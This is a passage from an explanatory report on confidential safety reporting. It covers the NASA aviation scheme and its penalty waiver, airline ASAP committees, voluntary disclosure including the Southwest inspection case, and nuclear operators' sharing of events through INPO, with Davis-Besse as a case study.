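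Bond was right that the old waiver went too far. A pilot could break a rule in full view of a control tower and escape penalty because a colleague had posted a form. Eisenbraun worried that people with an earlier violation would stop reporting and the mix of reports would change. Reynard, looking back after more than 15 years, thought keeping the broader waiver would eventually have ended both it and the scheme. He also thought a scheme might succeed without a waiver of penalties, but not without the ban on use.

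### When a mistake is not "inadvertent"

Judges have read "inadvertent and not deliberate" as two separate conditions. The leading case, *Ferguson v. NTSB*, went to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in 1982. The captain of a Western Airlines flight had landed at Buffalo, Wyoming, instead of his destination, Sheridan. He clearly had not meant to land there, and he had filed his report with NASA in time, but he still lost his licence for 60 days.

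The court held that an act is not inadvertent if it results from a purposeful choice. Flying at the wrong height is inadvertent if the pilot misread the instruments, but not if the pilot chose not to look at them. Twin & Turbine (2017), a magazine for pilots, reported that the FAA usually relies on this case when it refuses a waiver.

By that test, the pilot who confused two reservoirs should keep the waiver. In a variation on this case, the airspace is the security zone around Washington, where an aircraft needs a working transponder, and the pilot takes off despite suspecting that the transponder is faulty.

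The NTSB investigates accidents and also hears pilots' appeals against FAA penalties. It decided a similar case, *Administrator v. Schwarzmann*. Shackelford's *NTSB Rejects ASRP Waiver of Sanction for D.C. ADIZ Incursion* reports that the pilot had not considered cancelling the flight, consulting the local FAA office or getting a special permit to fly an aircraft that needed repair. The NTSB held that if he thought the transponder might be faulty, he should not have entered the zone until he was certain that it worked. It refused the waiver because he had chosen to take the risk, even though he may have hoped to comply with the rules.

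Experience can also count against a pilot. In *Moeslein v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2009), another appeals court upheld a finding that a flight instructor's two unauthorised entries into the Washington zone were not inadvertent. He had flown there before, and during both entries his transponder worked once somebody told him to switch it to the correct channel.

A pilot can lose the waiver by arguing the wrong defence. In *Administrator v. Ricotta*, which the law firm Shackelford describes, an airline-rated pilot failed to level off at his assigned altitude of 11,000 feet. He filed his report on time but blamed faulty equipment. The judge found that the equipment had worked. On appeal the pilot said that he had misread his instruments, but he could not explain how he had misread two independent altimeters. The NTSB upheld a 45-day suspension. By denying the error at first, the pilot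 had given up his best chance of showing that it was an honest mistake. Robert Sumwalt, a board member, agreed with the result but found the case troubling, because he thought professional pilots hardly ever leave their assigned altitude on purpose.

In 2016 a different appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, was more lenient. A pilot named Boeta had flown without a required authorisation, believing that another company's paperwork covered the flight. The NTSB decided that the violation was not inadvertent because he had failed to check the documents. *Boeta v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a case summary by Midpage, reports that the court reversed this decision and applied the waiver, which cancelled a 60-day suspension. Neither court's reading binds the other, so the outcome may depend on where a pilot appeals.

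The Fifth Circuit's reading seems closer to the scheme's purpose. Most errors worth learning from involve something a more careful person would have checked, and if every omitted check counts as a choice, the waiver covers very little. Even so, a pilot who is unsure about the waiver loses nothing by filing, because the ban on use applies whether or not the violation was inadvertent.

These protections don't cover accidents. If the airliner in the example had turned so sharply that a flight attendant broke a leg, the event would legally be an accident. Neither the waiver nor the ban on use would apply, and NASA would send the report to the NTSB and the FAA with the pilot's name on it.

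### Reports and alerts today

ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023. By its fiftieth anniversary in April 2026, it had received more than 2.3 million, according to *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the anniversary issue of NASA's *CALLBACK*. The issue gives the current rate as generally more than 10,000 a month, though both 2026 months in the table below were below 10,000.

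| Period | Reports received | Alerts issued |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of operation, 1976 | 1,464 | 130 |
| February 2026 | 8,846 | 36 |
| April 2026 | 9,881 | 52 |
| Total to April 2026 | over 2.3 million | over 8,150 |

NASA issued one alert for every 11 reports in 1976 and one for every 190 in April 2026. The rate could have fallen even if its analysts are as vigilant as before. The first reporters may have been describing hazards that had annoyed them for years, and airlines can now send NASA copies of reports that their staff have already filed internally.

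By the time Billings and colleagues wrote, recipients had replied to 108 of the 130 alerts from 1976, and the FAA or another recipient was taking action on 70.

Controllers wrote 44.5 percent of the reports in the late 1970s, nearly as many as pilots. In April 2026 they wrote 347 of the 9,881, or 3.5 percent, probably in large part because they now have their own programme. Airline and air taxi pilots wrote half of that month's reports. Connell estimated that about 42 percent of reports have nothing to do with breaking a rule, so not everyone who reports is seeking protection.

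The FAA can no longer see who reported, but it still controls the scheme's budget and therefore how many analysts NASA can afford to read the reports. When the government asked for comments on the scheme in 2025, Wiles reported in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that some people feared cuts, though officials had told AOPA that the review was routine.

### Britain's CHIRP

Other countries have copied the NASA model, including Britain in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Brazil in 1997. The British scheme is called the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP). NASA also runs a similar scheme for railways in the United States.

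CHIRP also keeps its reporters' names confidential and publishes their accounts, in bulletins called *FEEDBACK*. The main difference is that an independent charity runs CHIRP, while a government agency runs the American system. The British regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, helps to publicise the results. Its notice *CHIRP Drone/UAS FEEDBACK Edition 16* (2026) directed drone operators to a bulletin of four cases, one of them headed "I forgot my Drone was in the sky". Few people would volunteer that to a regulator under their own name, but other drone operators can learn from it without knowing who reported it.

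## Reporting inside an airline with the regulator at the table

NASA's analysts can telephone a pilot, but unlike an airline, they cannot retrain the pilot, rewrite the airline's checklists or check the story with anyone else. Many American airlines therefore also run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees report to a small committee from the company, the FAA and usually the union. The committee can find out who reported, and can ask that person to do something, such as retrain, in return for protection.

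According to the FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*, ASAP began as a trial for one airline's pilots, and the FAA published its first circular on it in January 1997. By January 2009, 73 airlines had signed 172 agreements covering pilots, mechanics, dispatchers and flight attendants, according to the Transportation Department Inspector General's audit *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009).

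### The agreement and the committee

*Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), an FAA advisory circular, contains the current rules. Each programme rests on a memorandum of understanding between the airline, the FAA and the employees' union, if they have one. The FAA supplies a template and does not accept agreements that depart from its rules. Any party may leave at any time and for any reason, but the committee must finish processing its existing reports under the old terms.

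The event review committee consists of an airline manager, a union representative and an FAA inspector. It decides by consensus, meaning that every member finds the decision acceptable, even if some would have preferred another. The members' superiors are not supposed to overrule them. If the committee cannot agree on a report of an apparent violation, the FAA member alone decides whether to accept the report.

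This arrangement depends heavily on the FAA's member being impartial. In January 2006 a contract mechanic died in El Paso while tracing an oil leak on an engine that two airline pilots were running. The pilots reported to ASAP within a day, and the committee accepted the accident into the programme. The FAA's member had once flown for the same airline. The inspector general found that this member later gave the airline and the union a confidential complaint in which another FAA inspector questioned the decision to accept the accident.

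The inspector general wanted the FAA to exclude all accidents because the FAA and the NTSB already investigate them. The FAA declined, arguing that employees might be more candid with a committee they trusted than with investigators. The 2020 circular still does not exclude accidents. By contrast, a pilot who reports an accident to NASA gets no protection.

### Following a report through the committee

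Suppose an airline crew climbs 400 feet above its assigned altitude because the first officer set the wrong figure in the autopilot. The captain corrects the error before anyone else notices and files a report that evening. The airline's ASAP manager records the report and sends it to the committee, with or without the captain's name.

Since 2018 federal law has presumed that such a report qualifies. Under the FAA circular, the committee rejects it only for certain reasons:

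- The conduct was reckless, meaning that it showed "gross disregard for, or deliberate indifference to, safety".
- The employee knowingly broke a rule, except in some emergencies. An earlier edition of the circular, which called this "intentional disregard for safety", gave the example of a mechanic who knowingly used an unauthorised lubricant on an engine valve to avoid a delay.
- The event appears to involve a crime, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or deliberate falsification. The FAA calls these the "Big Five".
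- The employee was not acting in the course of the job.

The committee may also reject a repeat of a mistake that it has already dealt with.

The captain's report is also "sole-source", because all the evidence of the event comes from it. The committee cannot reject a sole-source report for being late, which makes sense because without the report it would never have heard of the event.

In a variation, a controller saw the aircraft climb too high and told the FAA. Until 2015 the FAA would have closed the case with a warning notice or a letter of correction. It has since stopped issuing these for accepted reports, so an accepted report now leads to no FAA action against the reporter in either version. But the airline may still act on information it obtained independently, which could include the controller's account, although it may not use the captain's report to discipline the captain.

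The first officer, who made the mistake, has not reported anything. The committee can invite the first officer to file a report, which then receives the same treatment as the captain's. If the first officer does not, the possible violation goes to the FAA for investigation, so one employee's report can expose another.

The committee may ask both pilots to take corrective action, such as training, counselling or, if it doubts their competence, a new examination. The airline should keep the corrective action out of their training records and personnel files. If a pilot does not complete the action, the committee excludes the report and the FAA can investigate.

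The protection a rejected report keeps depends on why the committee rejected it. If the reason was one of the Big Five, the FAA and the airline may both use everything in the report. If it was something else, such as recklessness, the FAA may use basic facts like the flight number and the apparent violation to start its own investigation, but it may not use the rest of the pilot's account.

### How this differs from reporting to NASA

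NASA normally keeps the reporter's name from both the employer and the FAA, whereas under ASAP both may learn it at once. They need the name because the committee cannot retrain an unknown pilot or notice that someone has repeated a mistake.

NASA can alert people to a hazard but cannot make anybody remove it. An ASAP committee can require an employee to complete its training, and an employee who doesn't will lose protection. It has less power over the airline. If several crews set the wrong altitude because a display is confusing, the committee can recommend a change, and the airline may adopt it, alter it or refuse. The ASAP manager must record the reason for a refusal, and should tell both company and FAA management about problems of this kind.

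The reporter usually gains more from ASAP than from NASA's system. NASA's stamped strip can save a pilot from a fine or suspension, but the violation can still be recorded. An accepted ASAP report leads to no FAA action, and the employer may not punish anyone based on it, but the pilot has to trust the employer.

### The programmes that lapsed over discipline

That trust broke down at several airlines. Delta's pilots left ASAP in December 2006. Their union objected that the airline was ordering pilots who had filed reports to take extra check rides, in which an examiner tests a pilot's flying. According to Delta's managers, the union thought even interviewing these pilots was inappropriate. Pilots at US Airways and at Comair, a regional airline that Delta owned, also left ASAP after disputes about corrective action.

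American Airlines' programme ended in October 2008, during contract negotiations, after 14 years. Other airlines had used it as a model. The pilots' union accused the company of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses, NBC DFW reported. The two sides could not agree on how far American could punish a pilot for a reported event that it had also learned of independently. The Flight Safety Foundation said it was disappointed with both management and the union (*Foundation Regrets American Airlines' Safety Program Demise*, 2008).

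Delta's pilots returned to their programme in January 2009 at the FAA's urging. By that May, US Airways had restored its agreement and American was doing so. But in August 2010 Comair's mechanics left a programme they had joined only in 2008. Their union's district president said they no longer had "any faith" that the programme would follow the regulations (AIN, *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program*, 2010).

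The inspector general attributed much of the trouble to people mistaking ASAP for an amnesty, and blamed unclear FAA guidance. In the FAA's own surveys, the share of respondents who said that people saw the programme this way was 50 percent in 2005, 16 percent in 2006 and 25 percent in 2007. These figures are weak evidence, since the 2006 survey had only 12 participants.

The pilots' complaint about discipline is stronger than their complaint about retraining. A committee that could not ask for retraining could do little more than forgive mistakes. But radar, recorders and colleagues provide independent evidence of many mistakes, so a promise that covers only the report itself may do little to reassure a pilot who fears the employer. The 2020 circular defines "reckless" and "intentional" more clearly than the old guidance did, but it leaves the airline free to punish pilots on independent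 evidence.

A recent case at United Airlines raises a similar question. On a charter flight in April 2024, somebody filmed a baseball coach sitting in the captain's seat, reportedly while the captain was in the lavatory. The captain reported the event through United's version of ASAP, and United later dismissed both pilots. AVweb's *Whistleblower Hearing Begins In United Cockpit Breach Case* describes the hearing, which opened in May 2026. The captain argues that United retaliated against her for reporting, while United says it acted because of the security breach.

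According to an allegation in View from the Wing's *Baseball Coach Sat In United Cockpit During Flight* (2026), the committee accepted her report but, after the FAA replaced its member on the committee, excluded it because the coach had been drinking. The circular excludes reports that appear to involve alcohol but does not specify who must have been drinking.

### Flight recorders and controllers

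Airliners record hundreds of measurements throughout a flight. In a flight data monitoring programme, which American airlines call Flight Operational Quality Assurance, the airline downloads these recordings from ordinary flights. Software then picks out flights in which, for example, the aircraft approached the runway too fast. Usually only a few trusted people, often from the union, can match a flight to its crew. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using data from an approved programme to penalise the airline or its employees, except for crimes and deliberate acts.

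The recordings include events the crew never noticed, but they don't show why the crew acted as they did. A recording of United's approach to Dulles in 1974 would have shown the aircraft descending to 1,800 feet too early, but the airline would still have had to ask the pilots how they had understood the clearance.

Air traffic controllers have their own version of ASAP, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program. The FAA both employs and regulates them, so they have less separation between employer and regulator than airline employees do. The scheme has covered every FAA air traffic facility since October 2010 and had collected more than 58,000 reports by the end of 2012, according to the inspector general's testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee. However, the FAA was not using the reports well to find root causes. The inspector general had also warned in July 2012 that the scheme made it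 harder to discipline or remove unsafe controllers who reported their part in a serious event, according to Safety+Health's *OIG: FAA needs to improve incident reporting system oversight*.

### Voluntary disclosure and the Southwest case

An airline can also report its own violations under the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. The FAA forgoes a fine if the violation was inadvertent, does not call the airline's fitness into question, and was reported immediately, before the FAA learned of it elsewhere. The airline must also have stopped the violation at once, propose a lasting fix, and audit its own work. An employee's ASAP report often reveals such a violation, and the FAA can still accept the airline's disclosure afterwards. About 98 percent of the larger airlines have taken part since 2008, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA's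 Oversight of the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2014).

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks in the fuselages of older Boeing 737s. The airline kept flying the 46 affected aircraft for about eight days, until it had finished the inspections, the Los Angeles Times (2008) reported.

Southwest falsely stated in its formal disclosure on 19 March that it was in compliance, meaning that it had inspected or grounded every affected aircraft. Two FAA inspectors reported that their supervisor had knowingly let the airline keep flying the aircraft, and Southwest officials confirmed that he had given verbal permission. The DOT Office of Inspector General testified to Congress that several of the aircraft had meanwhile landed at airports where they could have been inspected. When Southwest inspected the affected aircraft, it found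 cracks in five.

One of the two inspectors, Bobby Boutris, had come across a Southwest aircraft at Chicago's Midway Airport that was being repaired for a crack. According to his testimony, as reported by the Los Angeles Times, he discovered that the aircraft's inspection was overdue and later that the airline had already told his supervisor about the problem. In March 2008 the FAA proposed fining Southwest $10.2 million, then a record. On 3 April a House committee held a hearing on the case. The committee's chairman, James Oberstar, had already blamed a "cozy relationship" between FAA and airline managers.

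Southwest did not qualify for leniency under the conditions above, because it had not stopped the violation. The programme's weakness was that one official could both accept the disclosure and waive the most urgent condition. Congress learned of this from the inspectors, not from any check built into the programme.

### What changed, and what auditors found later

The Transportation Secretary appointed an independent team, which made 13 recommendations after a 120-day review that members described in AeroSafety World (2008). The team called for higher-ranking FAA managers to approve disclosures and for better analysis of them. In response to the inspector general's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership Programs* (2008), the FAA began to require senior office managers to approve both the acceptance and the closure of each case. Under a 2012 law, the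 FAA also runs a whistleblower programme for safety disclosures from its own staff and airline employees, according to its audit office's annual report for 2015.

A second person's sign-off helps only if that person has evidence to check. In the 2014 audit, the inspector general examined 110 disclosures and found that 77 had no details of how FAA inspectors had followed up. Inspectors at seven of the ten FAA offices visited did not routinely review the airlines' own audits, and three airlines had not done any such audits. One airline missed a battery inspection, promised to upgrade the software that tracks such work, did not finish the upgrade and missed another inspection.

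The FAA also did not require airlines to state the root cause of a violation. At one major airline, a new FAA inspector accepted three disclosures of flights with too few flight attendants before realising that the FAA had already accepted nine similar ones. Over five years, another airline disclosed 31 violations of the rules on flying with broken equipment, and mostly corrected individual employees rather than its procedures. Airlines have some incentive to focus on individuals, because under the ASAP circular the committee's corrective action for an employee can count as the company's whole fix, but only if the FAA finds that the employee was entirely to blame.

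In 2015 the DOT Office of Inspector General found similar gaps in a separate disclosure programme for hazardous materials, including too little oversight and training to ensure that airlines' fixes worked.

### Pooling the airlines' data

ASAP reports stay on each airline's computers, so a committee may not know that another airline has the same problem. In one quarter, an airline received 310 reports and told the FAA about three improvements. The inspector general pointed out in 2009 that the FAA had no information about what the other reports described, and recommended a central database.

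In 2007 the FAA had begun a partial remedy, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system (ASIAS). The Mitre Corporation, a non-profit research contractor, built it to search ASAP reports together with other safety databases. Thirteen airlines had joined by 2009 and 41 by September 2020. By the FAA's count, those 41 accounted for 99 percent of airline operations.

Airlines worry about confidentiality, so access to the safety data they share is limited. In 2009 an executive board had to approve each query, and the results went to a joint team from industry and government, not to the public. FAA inspectors still had limited access in 2013, according to the inspector general's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress*. As of 2021 they could not see national trends that might have helped them decide what to look for at the airline they oversaw. An FAA order,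 first proposed in August 2025, now extends protection from disclosure to information that companies give to the US Aviation Safety Team and its member groups, according to AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*.

Wider access would let more inspectors spot a pattern, but it would also give sensitive data to the people who police the airlines that supply it. Having the data also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. In *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator* (2026), Bedford told senators that the FAA had data before the 2025 collision near Washington but failed to act on it.

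## How nuclear operators report to each other

When one of a reactor's two emergency pumps fails a test and the crew repairs it in time, the plant does not have to tell the NRC. It still records the failure, and other operators may well read about it. Operators exchange such reports, few of which the public sees, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an association they govern and fund.

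### Inside the plant

A worker who finds a problem at a nuclear plant, such as a failed pump, a puddle or a missing signature, writes a short note called a *condition report*. The staff of a typical American plant file several thousand of these a year. Managers grade each report by importance and assign somebody to deal with it. Plants call this system the corrective action programme. The NRC's quality rules require plants to correct problems with safety equipment promptly. If a problem is significant, the plant must also find the cause and prevent a repeat.

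Staff don't have to decide whether a problem was dangerous before they report it, so the programme catches many faults that the NRC's triggers miss. But so many reports are hard to read as a whole. In *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, says plants now use AI tools to find problems in these records that people might miss.

People may also stop reporting if it makes work for them, since plants often assign a problem to whoever raised it. Staff at Davis-Besse left some problems out of the programme for that reason, according to the NRC's 2002 *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*.

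Workers who do not trust their managers can go to the plant's employee concerns programme, a separate office that investigates complaints in confidence, or directly to the NRC, which stations inspectors at every plant. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids the plant's owner and its contractors from dismissing or otherwise punishing workers for going to the NRC, for raising a possible violation with their employer, or for refusing to take part in one they have pointed out. A worker who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate the worker with back pay. The NRC can separately fine the company.

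Nuclear workers usually report a fault in the plant or its management and want to keep their jobs, whereas pilots who write to NASA are often admitting a mistake. The regulation contains no waiver for a worker's own errors. An employer with a legitimate reason may still discipline a worker who has raised a concern, and workers who deliberately cause a violation on their own initiative get no protection.

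### How an event at one plant becomes a duty at the others

The President's Commission on Three Mile Island concluded in 1979 that obeying the regulations was not enough, and recommended that the industry set and police its own standards. The utilities founded INPO that year (GAO, *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1991). Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since. INPO now has 22 full members, a budget of about $110 million and some 375 staff, many of them on loan from plants, according to a chapter it wrote for NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026).

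Suppose the engineers find that their pump failed because of a badly made seal, which other plants may also have. They enter the event in INPO's database, where other members can read it. If the event has high priority, they must file a first record within six working days. For other events, they have about 30 days to file a first record, or 90 days to file a complete one.

INPO's staff then judge how significant the event is and whether something similar could happen elsewhere. AI software tags each event so that the staff can follow trends. If the lesson applies widely, INPO may issue an event report at one of four levels.

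| Level | What INPO sends | What members do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommendations on significant events, a critical issue or a worsening trend | Must comply |
| 2 | Recommendations on a concern that applies to much of the industry | Must comply |
| 3 | Notice of an important event and its lessons | Review it and act if appropriate |
| 4 | Analysis of a notable trend | Review it and act if appropriate |

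When INPO next visits a plant, its team checks whether the Level 1 and Level 2 recommendations have worked there. NASA's aviation scheme has no equivalent check.

Plants send INPO few of their condition reports. American plants were submitting more than 2,000 entries a year in total, or 30 to 40 each, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). If each plant's staff were writing several thousand condition reports a year, perhaps one in a hundred left the plant. INPO then narrows the selection further. A list that the NRC (1982) attached to a letter refusing to release INPO's reports contains 103 Significant Event Reports for 1981, but only 17 of the higher grade. The plant's selection is the riskier step, because INPO can find patterns only in the events that plants send.

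The exchange works best for physical faults in common equipment. INPO describes a plant that found scoring on a cylinder of an emergency diesel generator, which could have disabled the generator. Other plants read the report and were able to inspect their own generators before one broke down.

### Inspections, ratings and insurance

A team visits each plant about every two years. For a full peer review, the team has usually had 18 to 25 specialists, including staff from other plants. They examine maintenance, chemistry, training and leadership, and watch the operators handle emergencies in a simulator. At the end, the team privately tells the company's chief executive the results, including a score from 1 (best) to 5.

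INPO began assessing each plant's overall performance in 1983 and later began expressing the assessment as a numerical rating. A rating of 5 means the margin to nuclear safety is "substantially reduced". In 2007 INPO said no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade.

Chief executives must attend a meeting where INPO discusses the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Facing other executives there gives them a strong reason to know how their plants are doing. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

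The scores do occasionally leak. Bradshaw (2021), the business representative of a union local, wrote in a notice to members that their plant was currently an "INPO 2" and would hopefully become a 1.

If a company ignores INPO, INPO's chief executive contacts the company's chief executive and then may contact its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. INPO had never done this as of 2007, but it warned that suspension would limit a company's ability to buy insurance.

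INPO also gives its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the utilities set up for themselves, and says the results affect what members pay for insurance. Captive International (2019) reported a ratings agency's view that NEIL underwrites essentially all the property insurance of American nuclear utilities. If NEIL runs short of money, it can demand up to ten times a member's annual premium, though it had never used this power. An accident at one company's plant could therefore cost all the others money.

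The link to insurance gives plant managers a reason not to speak frankly to INPO's teams, since admitting a weakness could lower the plant's score and so raise the company's premiums. This is in tension with INPO's case for confidentiality, which is that staff speak frankly because INPO will use what they say privately and constructively. INPO doesn't offer managers anything like the waiver that a pilot gets from the FAA.

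### What the NRC sees and the public does not

If INPO discovers a breach of federal rules that the plant has not reported, INPO makes sure the NRC hears about it. The NRC also gets some of INPO's performance data, and NRC inspectors have access to the evaluations. In 1991 the inspectors had to read each evaluation but could not keep a copy or base regulatory action on it.

GAO found no evidence that the NRC was then relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although in 1982 the NRC had cut back one kind of team inspection because INPO was doing similar work. INPO's secrecy also left the public less informed. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided against issuing a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One case involved improperly set relief valves at three plants.

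The plants received a warning either way. Outsiders could still read much of the factual detail in the event reports that plants filed with the NRC, but they would not learn that the NRC thought the problem might affect other plants. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices whether or not INPO had written about the same thing. This seems right, since a duplicate notice takes little work and INPO could have kept its analysis private.

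INPO told GAO that publishing its evaluations would make utilities defensive, and that they would aim to meet the legal requirements instead of exceeding them and speak less openly to INPO's teams. That is plausible for the evaluations, which criticize named managers' work, but it is a weaker reason for withholding information about a faulty valve.

### Rees's explanation

The best-known explanation of why companies accept all this is in *Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees. After Three Mile Island, nuclear executives believed that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Each company's future therefore depended on the worst-run plant in the country, so even a selfish company had reason to make the others admit their failures and learn from them.

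INPO gives the same reason for its members' support. The industry's results have improved since the early 1980s, when a typical plant produced 63 percent of its possible output and had six automatic shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 percent of its possible output, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose had fallen to a seventh of its earlier level.

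These are INPO's figures, and they cannot show how much of the improvement INPO caused. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies earn more when their reactors keep running, so both may also have contributed. Outsiders also have trouble checking more recent claims. In a chapter dated January 2025, INPO wrote that halving the number of "consequential events" by 2030 was "proving to be challenging". A year later Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its annual targets every year. Both statements may be true, but the event records needed to check them are on a members-only website.

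Rees's argument depends on several conditions that other industries may lack. Companies must share the damage from an accident and know that they do. Nuclear operators meet this condition because the public tends to judge the technology as a whole and because the operators insure each other. It also helps that there are only twenty-two members, so their chief executives can meet in one room, where a bad score is embarrassing.

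Operators must also have little to lose by sharing. For decades most American utilities sold electricity in their own territories and did not compete. INPO says that they kept sharing after deregulation made some of them rivals, which supports Rees's view. But the companies now developing new kinds of reactor are competing for customers and investors, and they want to keep their designs secret. INPO is drawing up nondisclosure agreements so that it can talk to some of them, and has had little contact with others, many of which are developing very small reactors.

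Finally, peer pressure may work only when a regulator backs it. INPO's members know that the NRC can fine a plant or shut it down, so an executive who resists INPO risks regulatory action as well as embarrassment. American experience therefore cannot show that peer pressure would work without a regulator.

### Chernobyl and the international exchanges

The Soviet Union had warnings before the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. In November 1975 a fuel channel ruptured and part of the core was damaged in the Leningrad plant's first reactor, which had the same RBMK design as Chernobyl's. In September 1982 a fuel channel ruptured in Chernobyl's first reactor. Soviet authorities kept such accidents secret, and staff at other plants learned little about them.

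The most relevant warning came in 1983, when physicists found during tests of a new RBMK reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania that inserting the control rods to shut it down could at first increase its power. The chief designer wrote to the other plants, but nobody made the design changes he promised, and the plants did not adopt the precautions he recommended. When the operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button in 1986, this effect added power to a reactor that was already unstable. In a 1992 review, safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, criticised the poor exchange of safety information among Soviet operators, and between operators and designers.

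Secrecy explains why so little was learned from Leningrad. The Ignalina warning did reach the plants, but nobody made them act on it. The warnings after the 1977 near miss at Davis-Besse also had no effect, even though the United States was much more open than the Soviet Union.

Nuclear companies responded to Chernobyl by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. Its members share reports of events and send teams to review each other's plants, much as INPO's members do. INPO runs WANO's regional centre in Atlanta, which covers plants in countries including Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. INPO also passes reports from American plants to WANO and shares foreign reports with American plants.

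Politics has made it harder to share reports internationally. Place said that several utilities left WANO's Moscow centre for its Paris centre because of the war between Russia and Ukraine. INPO intends to give WANO all its event reports and main guidance documents, but according to the NRC volume, increasingly complex American export controls have reduced what it can share. These controls are meant to protect technology, but they might cause operators abroad to miss safety lessons.

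Governments have a separate exchange, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience. The IAEA runs it jointly with the Nuclear Energy Agency of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. A coordinator in each country, often at the regulator, submits reports of events with lessons for others. Only participating organisations can read the full reports, though the two agencies publish summaries from time to time.

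Countries choose which events to submit, and some report far more readily than others. The totals are therefore a poor measure of safety, as they are for voluntary reports in aviation.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

Davis-Besse had another near miss in March 2002, 25 years after the first. During a refuelling shutdown, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped. They found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches beside it. Water leaking from the reactor contained boric acid, which plants add to help control the nuclear reaction, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining remained to hold back the reactor's full pressure, which it was not designed to do. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water.

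An NRC inspection team found evidence of the corrosion going back at least to 1998, Nuclear Engineering International reported. That year the plant found that boric acid had badly corroded three nuts on a valve, dissolving one completely. It then taught its technical staff that red or brown boric acid deposits were a sign of corroding steel. Some of the people who later worked on the reactor lid missed the training, and others did not absorb it.

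During Davis-Besse's refuelling shutdown of 2000, staff found deposits on the lid and started cleaning them off. After one day somebody removed the equipment without asking the engineer in charge, and the crew moved the lid back on schedule. Some managers knew that acid remained. In May 2001 an engineer from the plant described the lessons of 1998 to an industry workshop.

Each of the plant's internal channels failed in some way. Staff classified some significant problems as routine in the corrective action programme, and an evaluation attributed the deposits to a different leak without good evidence. Quality auditors praised the cleaning after reading the condition report, without looking at the lid or the videotapes of it. Someone raised a concern about the extent of the cleaning with the ombudsman, who ran the employee concerns programme, but the ombudsman apparently did not process it.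 The number of engineers had also fallen from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001.

The plant was also poor at learning from others. When its staff reviewed outside experience, they did not include Licensee Event Reports, which any plant could read. In 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina, which had the same manufacturer, found dangerous cracks in its nozzles. Davis-Besse did not evaluate that event until May 2002, two months after finding its own cavity, according to the working notes in NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002).

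The NRC also had most of the relevant information. In 1993 it had accepted the industry's argument that plants would notice leaking nozzles before acid did serious damage. Some of its staff later learned of tests showing that acid could eat away about four inches of steel a year. In 2000 plant staff showed the NRC's resident inspector rust and boric acid on the lid, according to a 2004 GAO report. After Oconee, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of 2001. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until spring. The NRC began preparing an order to shut the plant down, but then let it run until 16 February.

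It is harder to establish what INPO knew, because its evaluations of the plant were confidential. It certainly knew about the general hazard, since one of its high-grade reports from 1981 was about corroded studs on reactor coolant pumps. In 1994 the NRC compared its own assessment of Davis-Besse with INPO's and found them in "substantial agreement". This is less reassuring because the NRC later missed the corrosion. The task force also found that some outside reviewers, whom it did not name, had noted the plant's history of leaks and the corroded nuts but had not connected them.

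Davis-Besse is therefore evidence against relying on confidential peer review to find a danger that a plant's own staff have grown used to. It is weaker evidence against confidentiality itself, because the plant also ignored public reports and the NRC missed the signs despite its legal powers. The case also shows a limit to Rees's argument, because more than 20 years after Three Mile Island, the threat to the whole industry had not stopped one company from putting production first.

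Peer pressure worked better after the Davis-Besse event. INPO issued a report later in 2002 recommending that managers at every plant discuss the event as a case study, assess their own respect for safety, and investigate unexplained conditions. According to INPO, every American nuclear plant had carried out the recommendations by 2007. INPO also warned in the report that Davis-Besse's habit of putting production ahead of safety might be a wider problem in the industry. The public learned of that warning only because somebody leaked the report to the New York Times (Ideastream Public Media, 2002).

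## What makes people and companies report

Someone who knows about a near miss can usually choose whether to report it. Even when the law requires a report, they have some choice if nobody else saw the event. Reporting schemes differ mainly in how they change what that person stands to gain or lose.

### The pilot's decision

A pilot gains from filing a report when the expected penalty avoided, plus the value the pilot places on safety, exceeds the expected cost of exposure plus the effort. In symbols:

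d × w × F + V > (1 − d) × e × F + c

- **F** is the full penalty, with lost pay, legal fees and worry all converted into money.
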